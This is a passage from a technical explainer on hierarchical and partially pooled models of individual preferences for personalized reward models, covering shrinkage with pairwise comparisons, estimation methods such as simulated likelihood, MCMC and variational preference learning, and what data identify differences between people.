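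Consistency effects change how reliably people choose the response they favour, but not which response that is. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They replace a fixed number that controls preference strength with a random one, and report an 11.2-point improvement in aggregate performance on one of their two models.

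The method that Imai and colleagues call a mixed logit does not partially pool across people. It averages over the random strength separately for each comparison, without using the annotator's identity, so it gives no estimate for any individual. The strength is also always positive, so the model cannot represent one person who likes long answers and another who likes short ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) similarly estimates one shared reward from people who differ in how rationally they choose.

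A large weight in the hierarchical model can reflect either a strong preference or unusually consistent answers, and telling them apart requires suitable data.

### How much one comparison reveals

The amount of pooling again depends on how precisely a person's own data determine their weight. The *Fisher information* measures how sharply the probability of the data changes with the weight. For a single feature, each comparison contributes $x^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the person's probability of choosing A. The reciprocal of the sum over a person's comparisons is approximately the sampling variance of their separate estimate.

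If the responses differ by one unit of the feature and the person is close to indifferent, $p$ is about one half and each comparison contributes 1/4. The sampling variance after $n$ comparisons is then about $4/n$. Putting this in place of $\sigma^2/n$ in the formula for ratings gives

$$\omega \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 4/n} = \frac{n}{n + 4/\tau^2}$$

The logistic curve fixes the noise variance at about 4 for an even comparison, so it no longer needs to be estimated separately. The half-weight count is therefore $4/\tau^2$.

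The table shows what this means for a feature that the average person neither likes nor dislikes. The last two columns use the median numbers of comparisons per person in PRISM (19) and Community Alignment (67).

| Standard deviation of tastes, $\tau$ | How often the middle two thirds of people choose the feature | Half-weight count | Weight on own data after 19 | Weight on own data after 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
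| 1 | 27% to 73% | 4 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 38% to 62% | 16 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 44% to 56% | 64 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

These weights are optimistic because the calculation counts every comparison as a test of the feature. Movva and colleagues found the sustainability feature in only 13% of Community Alignment pairs, or about nine of a typical annotator's 67. With a $\tau$ of 0.5, nine comparisons give a weight of 0.36, compared with 0.81 for all 67.

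Lopsided comparisons also contain less information, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$. A comparison in which the person would choose A 95% of the time has about a fifth of the information of an even one, and at 99% it has about 4%. Suppose two people's weights on length differ by 1. If they compare a long answer with an equally good short one, their chances of choosing the long one might be 62% and 38%. If the short answer is also plainly wrong, the chances might be 97% and 92%, so both people will usually choose the long one and we learn little about their tastes.

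With several features, the sum of $p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$ over a person's comparisons replaces $X^{\top}X/\sigma^2$ in the matrix formula. Since $p$ depends on the weights we are estimating, we have to fit the model iteratively.

### People who always answer the same way

A person's separate estimate can be infinite when it comes from comparisons, whereas an estimate from ratings is always finite. Marta's is infinite because she chose the short answer both times.

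Statisticians have long known of this problem from sport, where an unbeaten player gets an infinite ability score. It also seems to occur in one of Turner and Firth's lizard models. Two lizards lacked some measurements, so the software estimated their abilities directly instead of predicting them from features. One received an ability of 36.7 with a standard error of almost 39 million, which typically happens when the estimate is infinite and the software stops searching at a finite value.

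The prior prevents this. For comparisons that differ by one unit of a single feature, setting the derivative of the log posterior to zero gives the most probable weight, $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \mu + \tau^2\big(w - n\,\text{logistic}(\hat\theta)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the number of times the person chose the response with the feature, and the bracket is the gap between $w$ and the number the estimate predicts. This gap cannot exceed $n$, so the estimate stays within $n\tau^2$ of the population mean.

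To fill in the estimates for Marta, Owen and Priya, suppose $\mu$ is 0.42 and $\tau$ is 0.5, which fits a population that chooses long answers 60% of the time.

| | Marta | Owen | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers chosen | 0 of 2 | 16 of 20 | 60 of 200 |
| Weight from own data alone | −∞ | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| Weight with partial pooling | 0.16 | 0.89 | −0.74 |
| Chance of choosing a long answer | 54% | 71% | 32% |

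Other remedies make the estimate finite without using the population. Turner and Firth's software offers a correction by Firth, which in this simple case adds half a choice to each side. Marta's record becomes half a long answer out of three, which puts her chance of choosing a long answer at 17%. The estimate is now finite but still extreme, because it uses only her two choices.

With this prior, the model needs many consistent choices before it predicts that someone will almost always choose the same way. If Marta chose the short answer 20 times out of 20, the model would still give her a 28% chance of choosing a long one next time. As her estimate becomes more extreme, each further short answer she chooses is less surprising, so it changes the estimate less.

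Infinite estimates become much more common with many features. They arise whenever some combination of weights would predict all of a person's choices correctly, which is nearly always possible if there are more features than comparisons. With 32 features and 19 comparisons, most people would have no finite separate estimate, so a no-pooling model would need a penalty or prior to produce one.

The weights in the population distribution can also grow without limit. McFadden and Train describe this happening when everyone follows their own weights without error, because multiplying all the weights by a larger number then always improves the fit. They consider this rare in practice, because any real model leaves out something that affects choices.

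### Why the pooled fit is too flat

The complete-pooling estimate of the population mean is sound for ratings but too close to zero for pairwise comparisons, however much data there is.

Suppose half the population has a weight of 0 on long answers and the other half has a weight of 2, so the average weight is 1. The first half chooses long answers 50% of the time and the second half 88%, for an overall rate of 69%. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives a weight of 0.80, which is below the average. Strong preferences count for less than they should because a person's choice rate cannot go above 100%.

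For normally distributed weights, we can approximate the size of the effect. The logistic curve is close to the cumulative curve of a normal distribution, $\text{logistic}(z) \approx \Phi\big(z\sqrt{\pi/8}\big)$, and averaging that curve over a bell curve of weights gives another curve of the same shape but less steep. For comparisons that differ by one unit of one feature, the result is

$$\text{pooled weight} \approx \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\tau^2/8}}$$

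The pooled weight is about 5% too small when $\tau$ is 0.5, 15% when $\tau$ is 1 and 38% when $\tau$ is 2. If people choose long answers 60% of the time overall, the pooled weight is 0.41. But when $\tau$ is 2, the mean weight is about 0.65, and a person with that weight would choose long answers 66% of the time.

This matters when adding personalization to an existing reward model. Using the standard model's weights as $\mu$ would shrink everyone toward preferences weaker than the typical person's. It could also distort the balance between features, because the flattening is greater for features that people disagree about. Suppose the mean weight is 1 for both accuracy and humour, but $\tau$ is 0.25 for accuracy and 2 for humour. In comparisons that vary one feature at a time, the pooled weights would be about 0.99 and 0.62, as if the typical person cared much more about accuracy than humour.

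Rescaling the weights does not fully solve the problem, because a mixture of different Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this with two equally common types of people and three responses. One type gives the responses rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 1, 2 and 4. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds between the first and third responses must equal the sum of the log-odds for the two steps between them. In the mixed population, the steps are 1.00 and 1.42, which add up to 2.42, but the direct comparison gives 2.40, so no single set of rewards can reproduce all three log-odds.

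The discrepancy is tiny here, but flattening can also change which response comes out on top. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of people judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for people who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for people who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for people who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
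| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

A pooled reward model would rank the medium summary first because it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, even though it has the lowest average reward. Two of the three types prefer it to the long summary, and the third type's much stronger preference for the long summary cannot fully offset theirs.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the effect on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using real conversations but simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained in the usual way agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on, which removes the bias in theory, raised this to 93.9%. The remaining disagreements are presumably ordinary training error, so flattening accounted for perhaps 4% of pairs. The simulated users disagreed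 sharply by design, so the effect could be smaller among real people.

A hierarchical model avoids the bias if its assumptions about the population are right, because it applies the logistic curve to each person's weights before averaging. This requires an estimate of the variance $\tau^2$, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator can reliably recover it from anonymous comparisons. They avoid this problem by linking pairs of comparisons made by the same person. For anonymous data, *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) instead estimates the population's average weights from how long people take to choose.

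## How are the population and individual estimates computed?

For ratings, a few lines of algebra give the exact estimate, because multiplying two bell curves produces a third. Pairwise comparisons don't allow this. Let $y_j$ be 1 if a person chose response A in comparison $j$ and −1 if they chose B. If the person's weights are $\beta$, the probability of all their answers is

$$L_u(\beta) = \prod_j \text{logistic}(y_j\,\beta\cdot x_j)$$

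Multiplying $L_u$ by the prior gives a distribution with no formula for its average, because the logarithm of a logistic curve, unlike that of a bell curve, is not quadratic in $\beta$.

The population estimates have the same problem. To find out how well some values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ explain one person's answers, we have to average $L_u$ over all the weights that the person might have:

$$P_u(\mu, \Sigma) = \int L_u(\beta)\, N(\beta \mid \mu, \Sigma)\, d\beta$$

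McFadden and Train note that such probabilities usually require numerical integration or simulation. A computer can add up the values on a fine grid when there is one feature, but with ten features and 20 grid points for each, the grid would have about ten trillion points. Analysts instead draw random samples, find only the most probable weights, or train a neural network to produce the answer.

### Simulated likelihood, then conditioning

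Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, estimate the population first and the individuals afterwards. For trial values of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, they draw $R$ sets of weights from the population distribution and replace the integral with an average:

$$\tilde{P}_u = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} L_u(\beta^r)$$

They estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum simulated likelihood, searching for the values that maximize the sum of the logarithms of these averages over all customers.

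They then hold the population estimates fixed and calculate each customer's mean taste from a new set of draws:

$$\hat{\beta}_u = \frac{\sum_r \beta^r L_u(\beta^r)}{\sum_r L_u(\beta^r)}$$

This is a weighted average of possible people, in which a draw counts for more if it makes the customer's actual choices more probable.

Marta, for example, chose the short answer both times. The table uses five evenly spaced draws from the population in her example, whose weights on long answers have a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

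| Drawn weight on long answers | Chance of choosing short twice | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 31% | 36% |
| 0.16 | 21% | 25% |
| 0.42 | 16% | 18% |
| 0.69 | 11% | 13% |
| 1.07 | 7% | 8% |

The weighted average is 0.21, compared with 0.42 if all the draws counted equally. Five draws understate how much people vary, so they pull Marta's estimate too strongly toward the population. With thousands of draws, her estimate settles at about 0.16. The same shares are also used to compute the uncertainty of her estimate and the probability of her next choice.

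Revelt and Train tested the second stage on simulated customers whose true weights they knew. Each customer chose repeatedly among three options, and two of the weights varied across customers with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average results for those two weights.

| Choices per customer | Average error in a weight | Standard deviation of the estimates | Square of the standard deviation | $n/(n+5)$ |
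|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Without any individual data, the average error would be 0.80. The last two columns compare the results with the theory for ratings, under which the variance of the estimates across people equals the shrinkage weight times $\tau^2$. Since $\tau^2$ is 1 in this simulation, the squared standard deviation estimates the shrinkage weight. This estimate follows $n/(n+k)$ almost exactly, with a half-weight count $k$ of about 5, so the simple formula is a good approximation even for choices.

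Revelt and Train also applied the method to 361 American households choosing an electricity supplier. In each of 8 to 12 hypothetical situations, a household chose among four suppliers that differed in price, contract length and how familiar the company was. The researchers set aside each household's last choice and tried to predict it. Using only the population distribution, the model assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the supplier the household chose. Conditioning on the household's earlier choices raised this to 0.50.

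Individual estimates improved the prediction for 260 households, by 0.26 on average, and worsened it for the other 101, by 0.12. Revelt and Train suggest several reasons besides chance for the worse predictions. The last situation may have involved trade-offs that the earlier ones did not test, and the model left out attributes that had no clear effect on the population as a whole but may have mattered to some households.

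The method can also identify people whose preferences are opposite to the average. Most households disliked long contracts, and the average weight on an extra year was −0.21. The first household in the dataset had an estimated weight of 0.20, so a supplier could attract it with a long contract.

Conditioning also provides a test of the assumed population distribution. If the model is right, the individual distributions should average to the population distribution. In three of Revelt and Train's four models, the averages for time-of-day and seasonal pricing shifted away from the fitted population means and toward those of the fourth model, which required everyone to dislike these prices and fitted the data better. The shift occurred only when the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the population estimates, and Revelt and Train could not explain why.

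The main drawback is that the method needs many draws. The simulated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, which biases the population estimates unless the number of draws, $R$, is large. Chiou and Walker examine a less obvious problem, which is that simulation noise can hide the fact that the data cannot determine a model's parameters. With too few draws, the software may return reasonable-looking estimates even for such a model.

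In Revelt and Train's simulation, 1,000 draws did as well as 10,000, but only two weights varied. If a person's answers narrowed each of ten weights to a third of its spread in the population, only about one draw in 59,000 would fall in the region that fits those answers, and the estimate would depend on a handful of draws.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, keeps a current guess for every quantity in the model and repeatedly replaces each guess with a random draw that depends on the others. After enough rounds, the guesses occur about as often as their posterior probabilities imply. Bansal, Krueger and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models*, describe the standard version for choice models. Leaving out weights that are the same for everyone, each round has three steps:

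1. Draw a new $\mu$ from a bell curve centred on the average of everyone's current weights, with covariance $\Sigma/N$ for $N$ people.
2. Draw a new $\Sigma$ from a distribution that depends on how widely those weights scatter around $\mu$.
3. For each person, propose a small random change to their weights, and either accept it or keep the old ones.

The first two steps are easy because the population model uses bell curves. The last needs a proposal because a person's posterior has no standard form. To decide whether to accept, the computer calculates

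$$r = \frac{L_u(\beta_{\text{new}})\,N(\beta_{\text{new}} \mid \mu, \Sigma)}{L_u(\beta_{\text{old}})\,N(\beta_{\text{old}} \mid \mu, \Sigma)}$$

and accepts the new weights if $r$ is larger than a random number between 0 and 1. The integral that made the problem hard would appear in both the top and the bottom of this fraction, so it cancels.

Suppose Marta's current weight is 0.42 and the computer proposes changing it to 0.10. Her two short answers are 1.43 times as probable under the new weight, but the new weight is 0.81 times as probable in the population. The product is 1.17, so the computer accepts the change. It would accept the reverse move 86% of the time. Over many rounds, Marta's sampled weight varies around her posterior average, and its spread measures the uncertainty.

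In this form of partial pooling, people's weights determine $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which then determine how strongly the model pulls each person toward the population in the next step. The estimates also average over the uncertainty in $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so the method is full Bayes rather than empirical Bayes.

Bansal and colleagues list several drawbacks of this method, including long computations, the storage needed for the draws, and the difficulty of knowing when the process has run long enough. Successive draws are nearly identical if the proposed changes are too small, and the computer rejects most of the changes if they are too large. Bansal and colleagues therefore adjust the size continually so that the computer accepts about 30% of them.

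General-purpose software can be much slower than the standard procedure. In one comparison, the standard procedure took 12 minutes, while Stan had to run overnight. A faster option is variational Bayes, which searches for the simple distribution closest to the posterior. In one set of simulations, the quickest version was up to 16 times faster than MCMC and about as accurate.

With enough data, simulated likelihood and MCMC should give the same answers. *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths* (Huber and Train, 2000) tested this on the same 361 electricity customers. For every attribute, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of at least 0.975 across customers. MCMC correctly predicted 71% of the held-out choices among four suppliers and simulated likelihood predicted 72%. Their predictions agreed for more than 96% of customers.

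Huber and Train conclude that choosing between MCMC and simulated likelihood is mostly a matter of convenience. MCMC works better with many correlated tastes, because simulated likelihood requires a derivative for every entry of $\Sigma$. Simulated likelihood makes it easier to replace the normal distribution with another, although the search for the best parameters can then get stuck.

Both methods require judgment. Akinc and Vandebroek found in *Estimating the mixed logit model by maximum simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes* that hierarchical Bayes estimates depend heavily on the prior, and maximum simulated likelihood estimates depend heavily on the type and number of draws.

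### Penalized fitting on frozen features

These methods suit models with perhaps a few dozen features. Reward models often use a language model's internal features, which may number in the thousands. With 4,096 features, $\Sigma$ would have about 8.4 million distinct entries.

Penalized fitting avoids estimating $\Sigma$. The developer first runs every response through a language model once and saves the resulting features, which stay frozen from then on. The remaining task is a logistic regression with a shared vector of weights, $v$, and a deviation, $d_u$, for each person:

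$$\text{loss} = -\sum_u \sum_j \log\,\text{logistic}\big(y_j\,(v + d_u)\cdot x_j\big) + \lambda\sum_u \lVert d_u \rVert^2$$

If every entry of $d_u$ has a Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, the corresponding penalty weight $\lambda$ is $1/(2\tau^2)$, much as in ridge regression for ratings. The penalty affects $d_u$ less for people with more answers, because their answers add more terms to the first sum.

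Eldagla and colleagues use a more compact version called Reward Basis Decomposition. They save 4,096 features for each response and learn eight reward directions that all users share, so a user's deviation consists of eight numbers instead of 4,096. Their loss averages over all the comparisons in the dataset, not within each user, so users with more comparisons still deviate further from the population estimate. For a new user, they keep the shared parts fixed and fit only the deviation, using 5 to 50 comparisons.

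Learning the directions and weights together makes the result depend on the random starting point. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, changing the starting point shifted validation accuracy by about 0.03, while changing the penalty shifted it by only about 0.001. They had to start every run from the same point, because otherwise differences between starting points would have determined which penalty looked best.

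The method finds only the most probable weights, so it reports no uncertainty. A developer could approximate the uncertainty from the curvature of the loss at its minimum. In the earlier example, this gives standard deviations of about 0.47 for Marta, 0.35 for Owen and 0.14 for Priya. Marta's is barely below the population's 0.5 because we have learned very little about her from her two answers.

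Penalized fitting also corrects only part of the flattening that affects a fully pooled model. In the earlier example with a $\tau$ of 2, the true mean weight was about 0.65 and the pooled estimate was 0.41. If each person has answered only once, the joint fit gives a shared weight of about 0.48 even with the correct penalty, because it uses each person's most probable deviation instead of averaging over all possible deviations.

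### Why the penalty needs separate evidence

Treating $\lambda$ as one more parameter and minimizing the loss over it would always give $\lambda = 0$, because the penalty term can only add to the loss. Each person's estimate would then fit their own answers as closely as possible.

Writing the penalty as a proper probability distribution causes the opposite failure. A bell curve gets taller as it gets narrower, so the log posterior gains a term $-\log\tau$ for every entry of every person's deviation. If we set all the deviations to zero and let $\tau$ shrink toward zero, this term grows without limit, so the best fit is complete pooling, however much people disagree.

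Both attempts fail because they choose the deviations and the penalty together. The *marginal likelihood* avoids this by averaging over the deviations that people might have, as in the integral $P_u$. It is lower when $\tau$ is too small to account for the differences between people's answers, or so large that the model spreads its probability over extreme tastes that nobody has. In the ratings example, where people's averages had a variance of 200 and noise accounted for 100 of it, the marginal likelihood is highest when $\tau^2$ is 100. Simulated likelihood maximizes the marginal likelihood directly, and MCMC averages over the values of $\Sigma$ that the marginal likelihood supports.

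When the integral takes too much computation, the penalties can be chosen using held-out answers instead. Eldagla and colleagues reserve 20% of conversation turns for choosing the penalties and another 20% for the final test. They try five values each for the penalties on the shared weights and on the deviations. Splitting by turn matters in Community Alignment because each choice produces three comparisons with the same winner. If some of these were in the training data and others in the validation data, the model could do well just by recognizing the winner.

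Held-out accuracy can be insensitive to the amount of pooling. A difference of 0.001 between penalties hardly distinguishes strong pooling from weak, which is unsurprising because the deviations did not reliably improve predictions in that study. Accuracy also ignores the model's confidence. Held-out log-likelihood should be more sensitive to the amount of pooling because it penalizes confident mistakes more than less confident ones.

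### Networks that estimate a person in one pass

The methods above do new calculations for every new person. *Amortized inference* does most of the computation in advance, by training a neural network on many people to convert a set of comparisons into an estimate. A new person then needs only one pass through the network. The estimates are partially pooled only if the network also learns to keep them close to the population estimate when a person has given few comparisons.

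**Variational preference learning.** Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced this approach to reward models for language. An encoder network takes several of a user's comparisons and returns a bell curve, $q$, over a list of numbers $z$ that describes the user. A second network, the decoder, calculates the reward of a response for a given $z$. Training maximizes

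$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{answers}\mid z)\big] - c\,\text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, N(0, I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second measures how far $q$ is from the prior, a standard normal distribution. If $q$ is a one-dimensional normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, this distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2)$. It is zero when $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, so an encoder that has learned nothing about a user does best by returning the prior.

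This is close to a hierarchical model. If the decoder is a weighted sum, $(\mu + Mz)\cdot x$, the users' weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $MM^{\top}$, and training the decoder estimates both. If the encoder is also perfectly flexible, and training applies the penalty once per user against the total for all of that user's answers, then $c = 1$ gives the exact posterior. Setting $c = 2$ makes each answer count as half an answer, which doubles the half-weight count.

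Real networks are not guaranteed to behave this way, but Poddar and colleagues found some of this behaviour in experiments. They simulated users who judged responses by different criteria, and personalized the reward using two to eight survey answers. When they flipped half of these answers at random, which left no information about the user, accuracy fell to that of an ordinary shared reward model. They also used the uncertainty in $z$ to choose the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

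The approach can also fail silently. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that with sparse data and a powerful decoder, training can end in posterior collapse, where the decoder ignores $z$ and everyone receives the same reward. Like a variance estimate of zero in a simpler model, this doesn't prove that people agree. In their tests, simulated users with different preferences formed separate clusters when the data concerned favourite pets, but merged into one when the prompts were more varied.

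Kim and Kim check whether an encoder has collapsed by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary person with opposite tastes. In their example, a working encoder gave the two people opposite values of $z$, while a collapsed one gave them nearly the same value. As a remedy, they train the encoder to produce opposite values.

Developers may also discard an estimate's uncertainty. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a version of variational preference learning that sets the variance to zero during evaluation, so an estimate based on two answers gets as much weight as one based on many.

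**Variational reward factorization.** Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, convert each comparison into its own bell curve, with mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$, and combine them:

$$m_u = \frac{\sum_i m_i/s_i^2}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}, \qquad s_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/s_i^2}$$

More certain comparisons get more weight, and the uncertainty falls as comparisons accumulate. The formula has no term for the population. If every comparison gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, the estimate is 1 after either one comparison or four. With a standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), it would be 0.5 after one comparison and 0.8 after four.

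The population influences each user's estimate through a set of shared bell curves, each representing a style of preference and paired with its own reward function. Training pulls each user's bell curve toward these shared curves. The user's reward is a weighted average of the reward functions, with more weight on styles whose curves are closer to the user's in both mean and standard deviation. If the shared curves all have the same standard deviation, the user's uncertainty adds equally to every distance and has no effect on the weights. If their standard deviations differ, an uncertain user's weights shift toward styles with similar uncertainty, which need not be typical of the population. The method therefore measures how scarce a user's data is but doesn't directly use that to shrink the estimate toward the population.

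The method performs somewhat better than a shared reward on real people. For new users in PRISM, Lee and colleagues report a pair accuracy of 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for a shared Bradley–Terry model and 58.8% for variational preference learning. Calibration improved more: across new and existing users, the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities fell from 0.084 with the shared model to 0.027. Part of this calibration gain may have little to do with personalization, since the method also moves predictions toward 50% whenever the reward functions disagree.

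Speed is the clearest advantage. Estimating a user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that run a new optimization for each user. These times exclude running the language model on the user's comparisons. For a million users, the estimates would take about ten minutes instead of a day or more, but for a few thousand users the difference hardly matters.

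**In-context reward adaptation.** A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also adapt to examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, apply this to preferences. They analyse a simplified transformer that predicts a new choice, with feature difference $x_q$, from $N$ earlier ones:

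$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \text{logistic}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j\,x_j^{\top}U\,x_q\right)$$

Training on many people determines the matrix $U$. Because the formula averages over a person's examples, the number of examples doesn't affect the strength of the prediction. Marta would get exactly the same estimate from choosing the short answer 2 times out of 2 as from choosing it 200 times out of 200, whereas a hierarchical model would give weights of 0.16 and −2.7 respectively. The matrix can build in a suitable amount of shrinkage for the number of examples used in training, but it can't adjust to people who supply more or fewer.

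Sun and colleagues also prove that the predictions for some people stay wrong even with unlimited examples. With one feature, the average approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the person's true weight. This levels off as $\theta$ grows, so multiplying it by a fixed number cannot recover $\theta$ for everyone. If $U$ is correct for people with a weight of 1, it gives people with a weight of 3 an estimate of 1.96. The model then assigns a probability of 88% to a choice they make 95% of the time.

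The simplified transformer seems a more likely cause of this failure than binary preferences, which is the explanation Sun and colleagues give. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's weights from enough binary choices if the choices are varied and not perfectly predictable. Still, a full transformer, GPT-2, had similar trouble in their simulations, with 93% accuracy for people like those in the training data and 69% for people drawn from a different population.

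One method records how long people take to choose, since quick decisions tend to indicate strong preferences. In a study of 42 people choosing between foods, using these times raised GPT-2's accuracy for a new group of people from 63% to 71% with 16 examples. The method gives a probability for the next choice but no measure of uncertainty about the person's preferences.

### Choosing a method

For a few dozen readable features, MCMC is the safest choice because it estimates the amount of pooling and the uncertainty together. For thousands of internal features, penalized fitting is more practical. A developer could also combine the two by learning a few shared reward directions, then running MCMC on each person's weights for those directions. With eight directions, $\Sigma$ has only 36 distinct entries. Amortized inference makes the most sense when there are too many new users to fit individually,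 but its shrinkage needs testing on people with different numbers of answers.

| Method | Does the pull toward the population weaken with more answers? | Uncertainty about the person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated likelihood | Yes | Yes | Many draws, especially with many features |
| MCMC | Yes | Yes, including uncertainty about the population | Long runs that need checking |
| Penalized fitting | Yes, unless the loss averages within each person | No, without an extra approximation | Choosing the penalty on separate data |
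| Variational preference learning | Only if the network learns it | Yes, though developers may discard it | Training on many people, with a risk of collapse |
| Variational reward factorization | Not directly | Yes | Training on many people |
| In-context reward adaptation | No, in the simplified model | No | Training on many people, and lasting errors for unusual ones |

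## What must the data contain to reveal differences between people?

Partial pooling depends on the between-person variance, $\tau^2$, which some kinds of data can't reveal. Statisticians say that data *identify* a quantity if different values of it would produce different patterns in an unlimited supply of that data. If two populations with different values of $\tau^2$ would give the same pattern of answers, a developer can't tell them apart by collecting more answers of the same kind.

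### One answer each, or two

Suppose we ask people to choose between responses A and B. In an indifferent population, each person chooses A with probability 0.5. In a divided population, half the people choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1.

| | Indifferent population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each: share choosing A | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers each: share whose answers match | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |

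If each person gives only one answer, the two populations look the same no matter how many people we ask, but we can tell the populations apart if each person gives a second answer.

The same approach works for any question. If $p$ is a person's chance of choosing A, then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person's two answers disagree}) = 2\,\text{Var}(p)$$

In the divided population, the gap is 50% minus 18%, or 32 percentage points, and the variance of $p$ is half that, 0.16. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this relation between the gap and the variance, in different notation, in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Anonymous answers supply only the first term of that difference, so a 50:50 split is compatible with any variance from zero to the maximum of 0.25.

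A 50:50 split can also have a third explanation: people find the responses equally good, or dislike both, and choose only because the software requires it. Repeating questions can't distinguish this from ordinary noise, but letting people decline to choose can. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule using only anonymous choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalize or ask for more information. The rule became reliable when the data included both repeated questions and an option to decline.

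To convert the variance of $p$ to $\tau^2$, we need to assume a curve linking rewards to choices. Shirali and colleagues divide the variance by the square of the curve's slope at the average reward difference. This is accurate when people differ modestly, but in the divided population it gives 2.6 instead of the true log-odds variance of 4.8. Their method doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice, because they train a model on pairs of answers from the same person to different questions, then use it to predict how that person would answer two copies of one question.

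Two answers per person also reveal little about the shape of the population. Suppose 32% of people always choose A, 32% never do and 36% are indifferent. A person's two answers would match 82% of the time, as in the divided population. Telling the two populations apart takes four answers per person. All four would match 68.5% of the time in this population and 65.6% of the time in the divided one.

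### Two options or three

Another solution is to offer more than two options per question. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider people who each answer one question and whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot identify how the weights are distributed across people, even with infinitely many people.

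In their proof, half of the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$. Every comparison then splits 50:50, whatever the responses and however large $\beta$ is. The same cancellation can hide disagreement in any population, because replacing some indifferent people with equal numbers at $\beta$ and $-\beta$ leaves every pairwise result unchanged.

Assuming that weights follow a bell curve across people can solve this problem when the average weight isn't zero. If the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$ are both 1, about 84% of people like the feature. As the difference in the feature between two responses grows, the share of people choosing the one with more of it levels off at 84% instead of approaching 100%. The estimate of $\tau$ then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

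Three options can reveal the division directly. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response differ by equal steps in length, and people in the divided population choose the longer of two neighbouring responses with probability 0.9 or 0.1. If everyone picks one favourite from the three, the results are:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent population | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Divided population | 45% | 10% | 45% |

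A shared dislike of medium responses can't explain the divided population's choices. The medium response wins half of its comparisons with the long one, whereas it would win only 18% if everyone had the same rewards.

The general theorem comes from economics, where Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari proved it in 2012. Chidambaram and colleagues applied it to preference data. The theorem requires at least three options, features that vary enough in every direction, and a population without too many extreme weights. People's weights must also be unrelated to the prompts and responses they see. One favourite from each person is enough, without a full ranking of the options.

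Even when differences between people are identifiable in principle, estimates from a realistic amount of data may still be poor. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one answer per user. Offering three options instead of two raised accuracy for the opposite types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, but lowered it for the third type from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with the true types known scored between 71% and 77%.

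The impossibility result no longer applies when the data link several answers to the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairwise comparisons can identify one person's weights, although this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features. Estimating $\tau^2$ requires far fewer answers per person, and two from each of many people can be enough.

Community Alignment has both advantages, but splitting each four-way choice into three separate pairwise comparisons throws away some of this information.

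### Taste or consistency?

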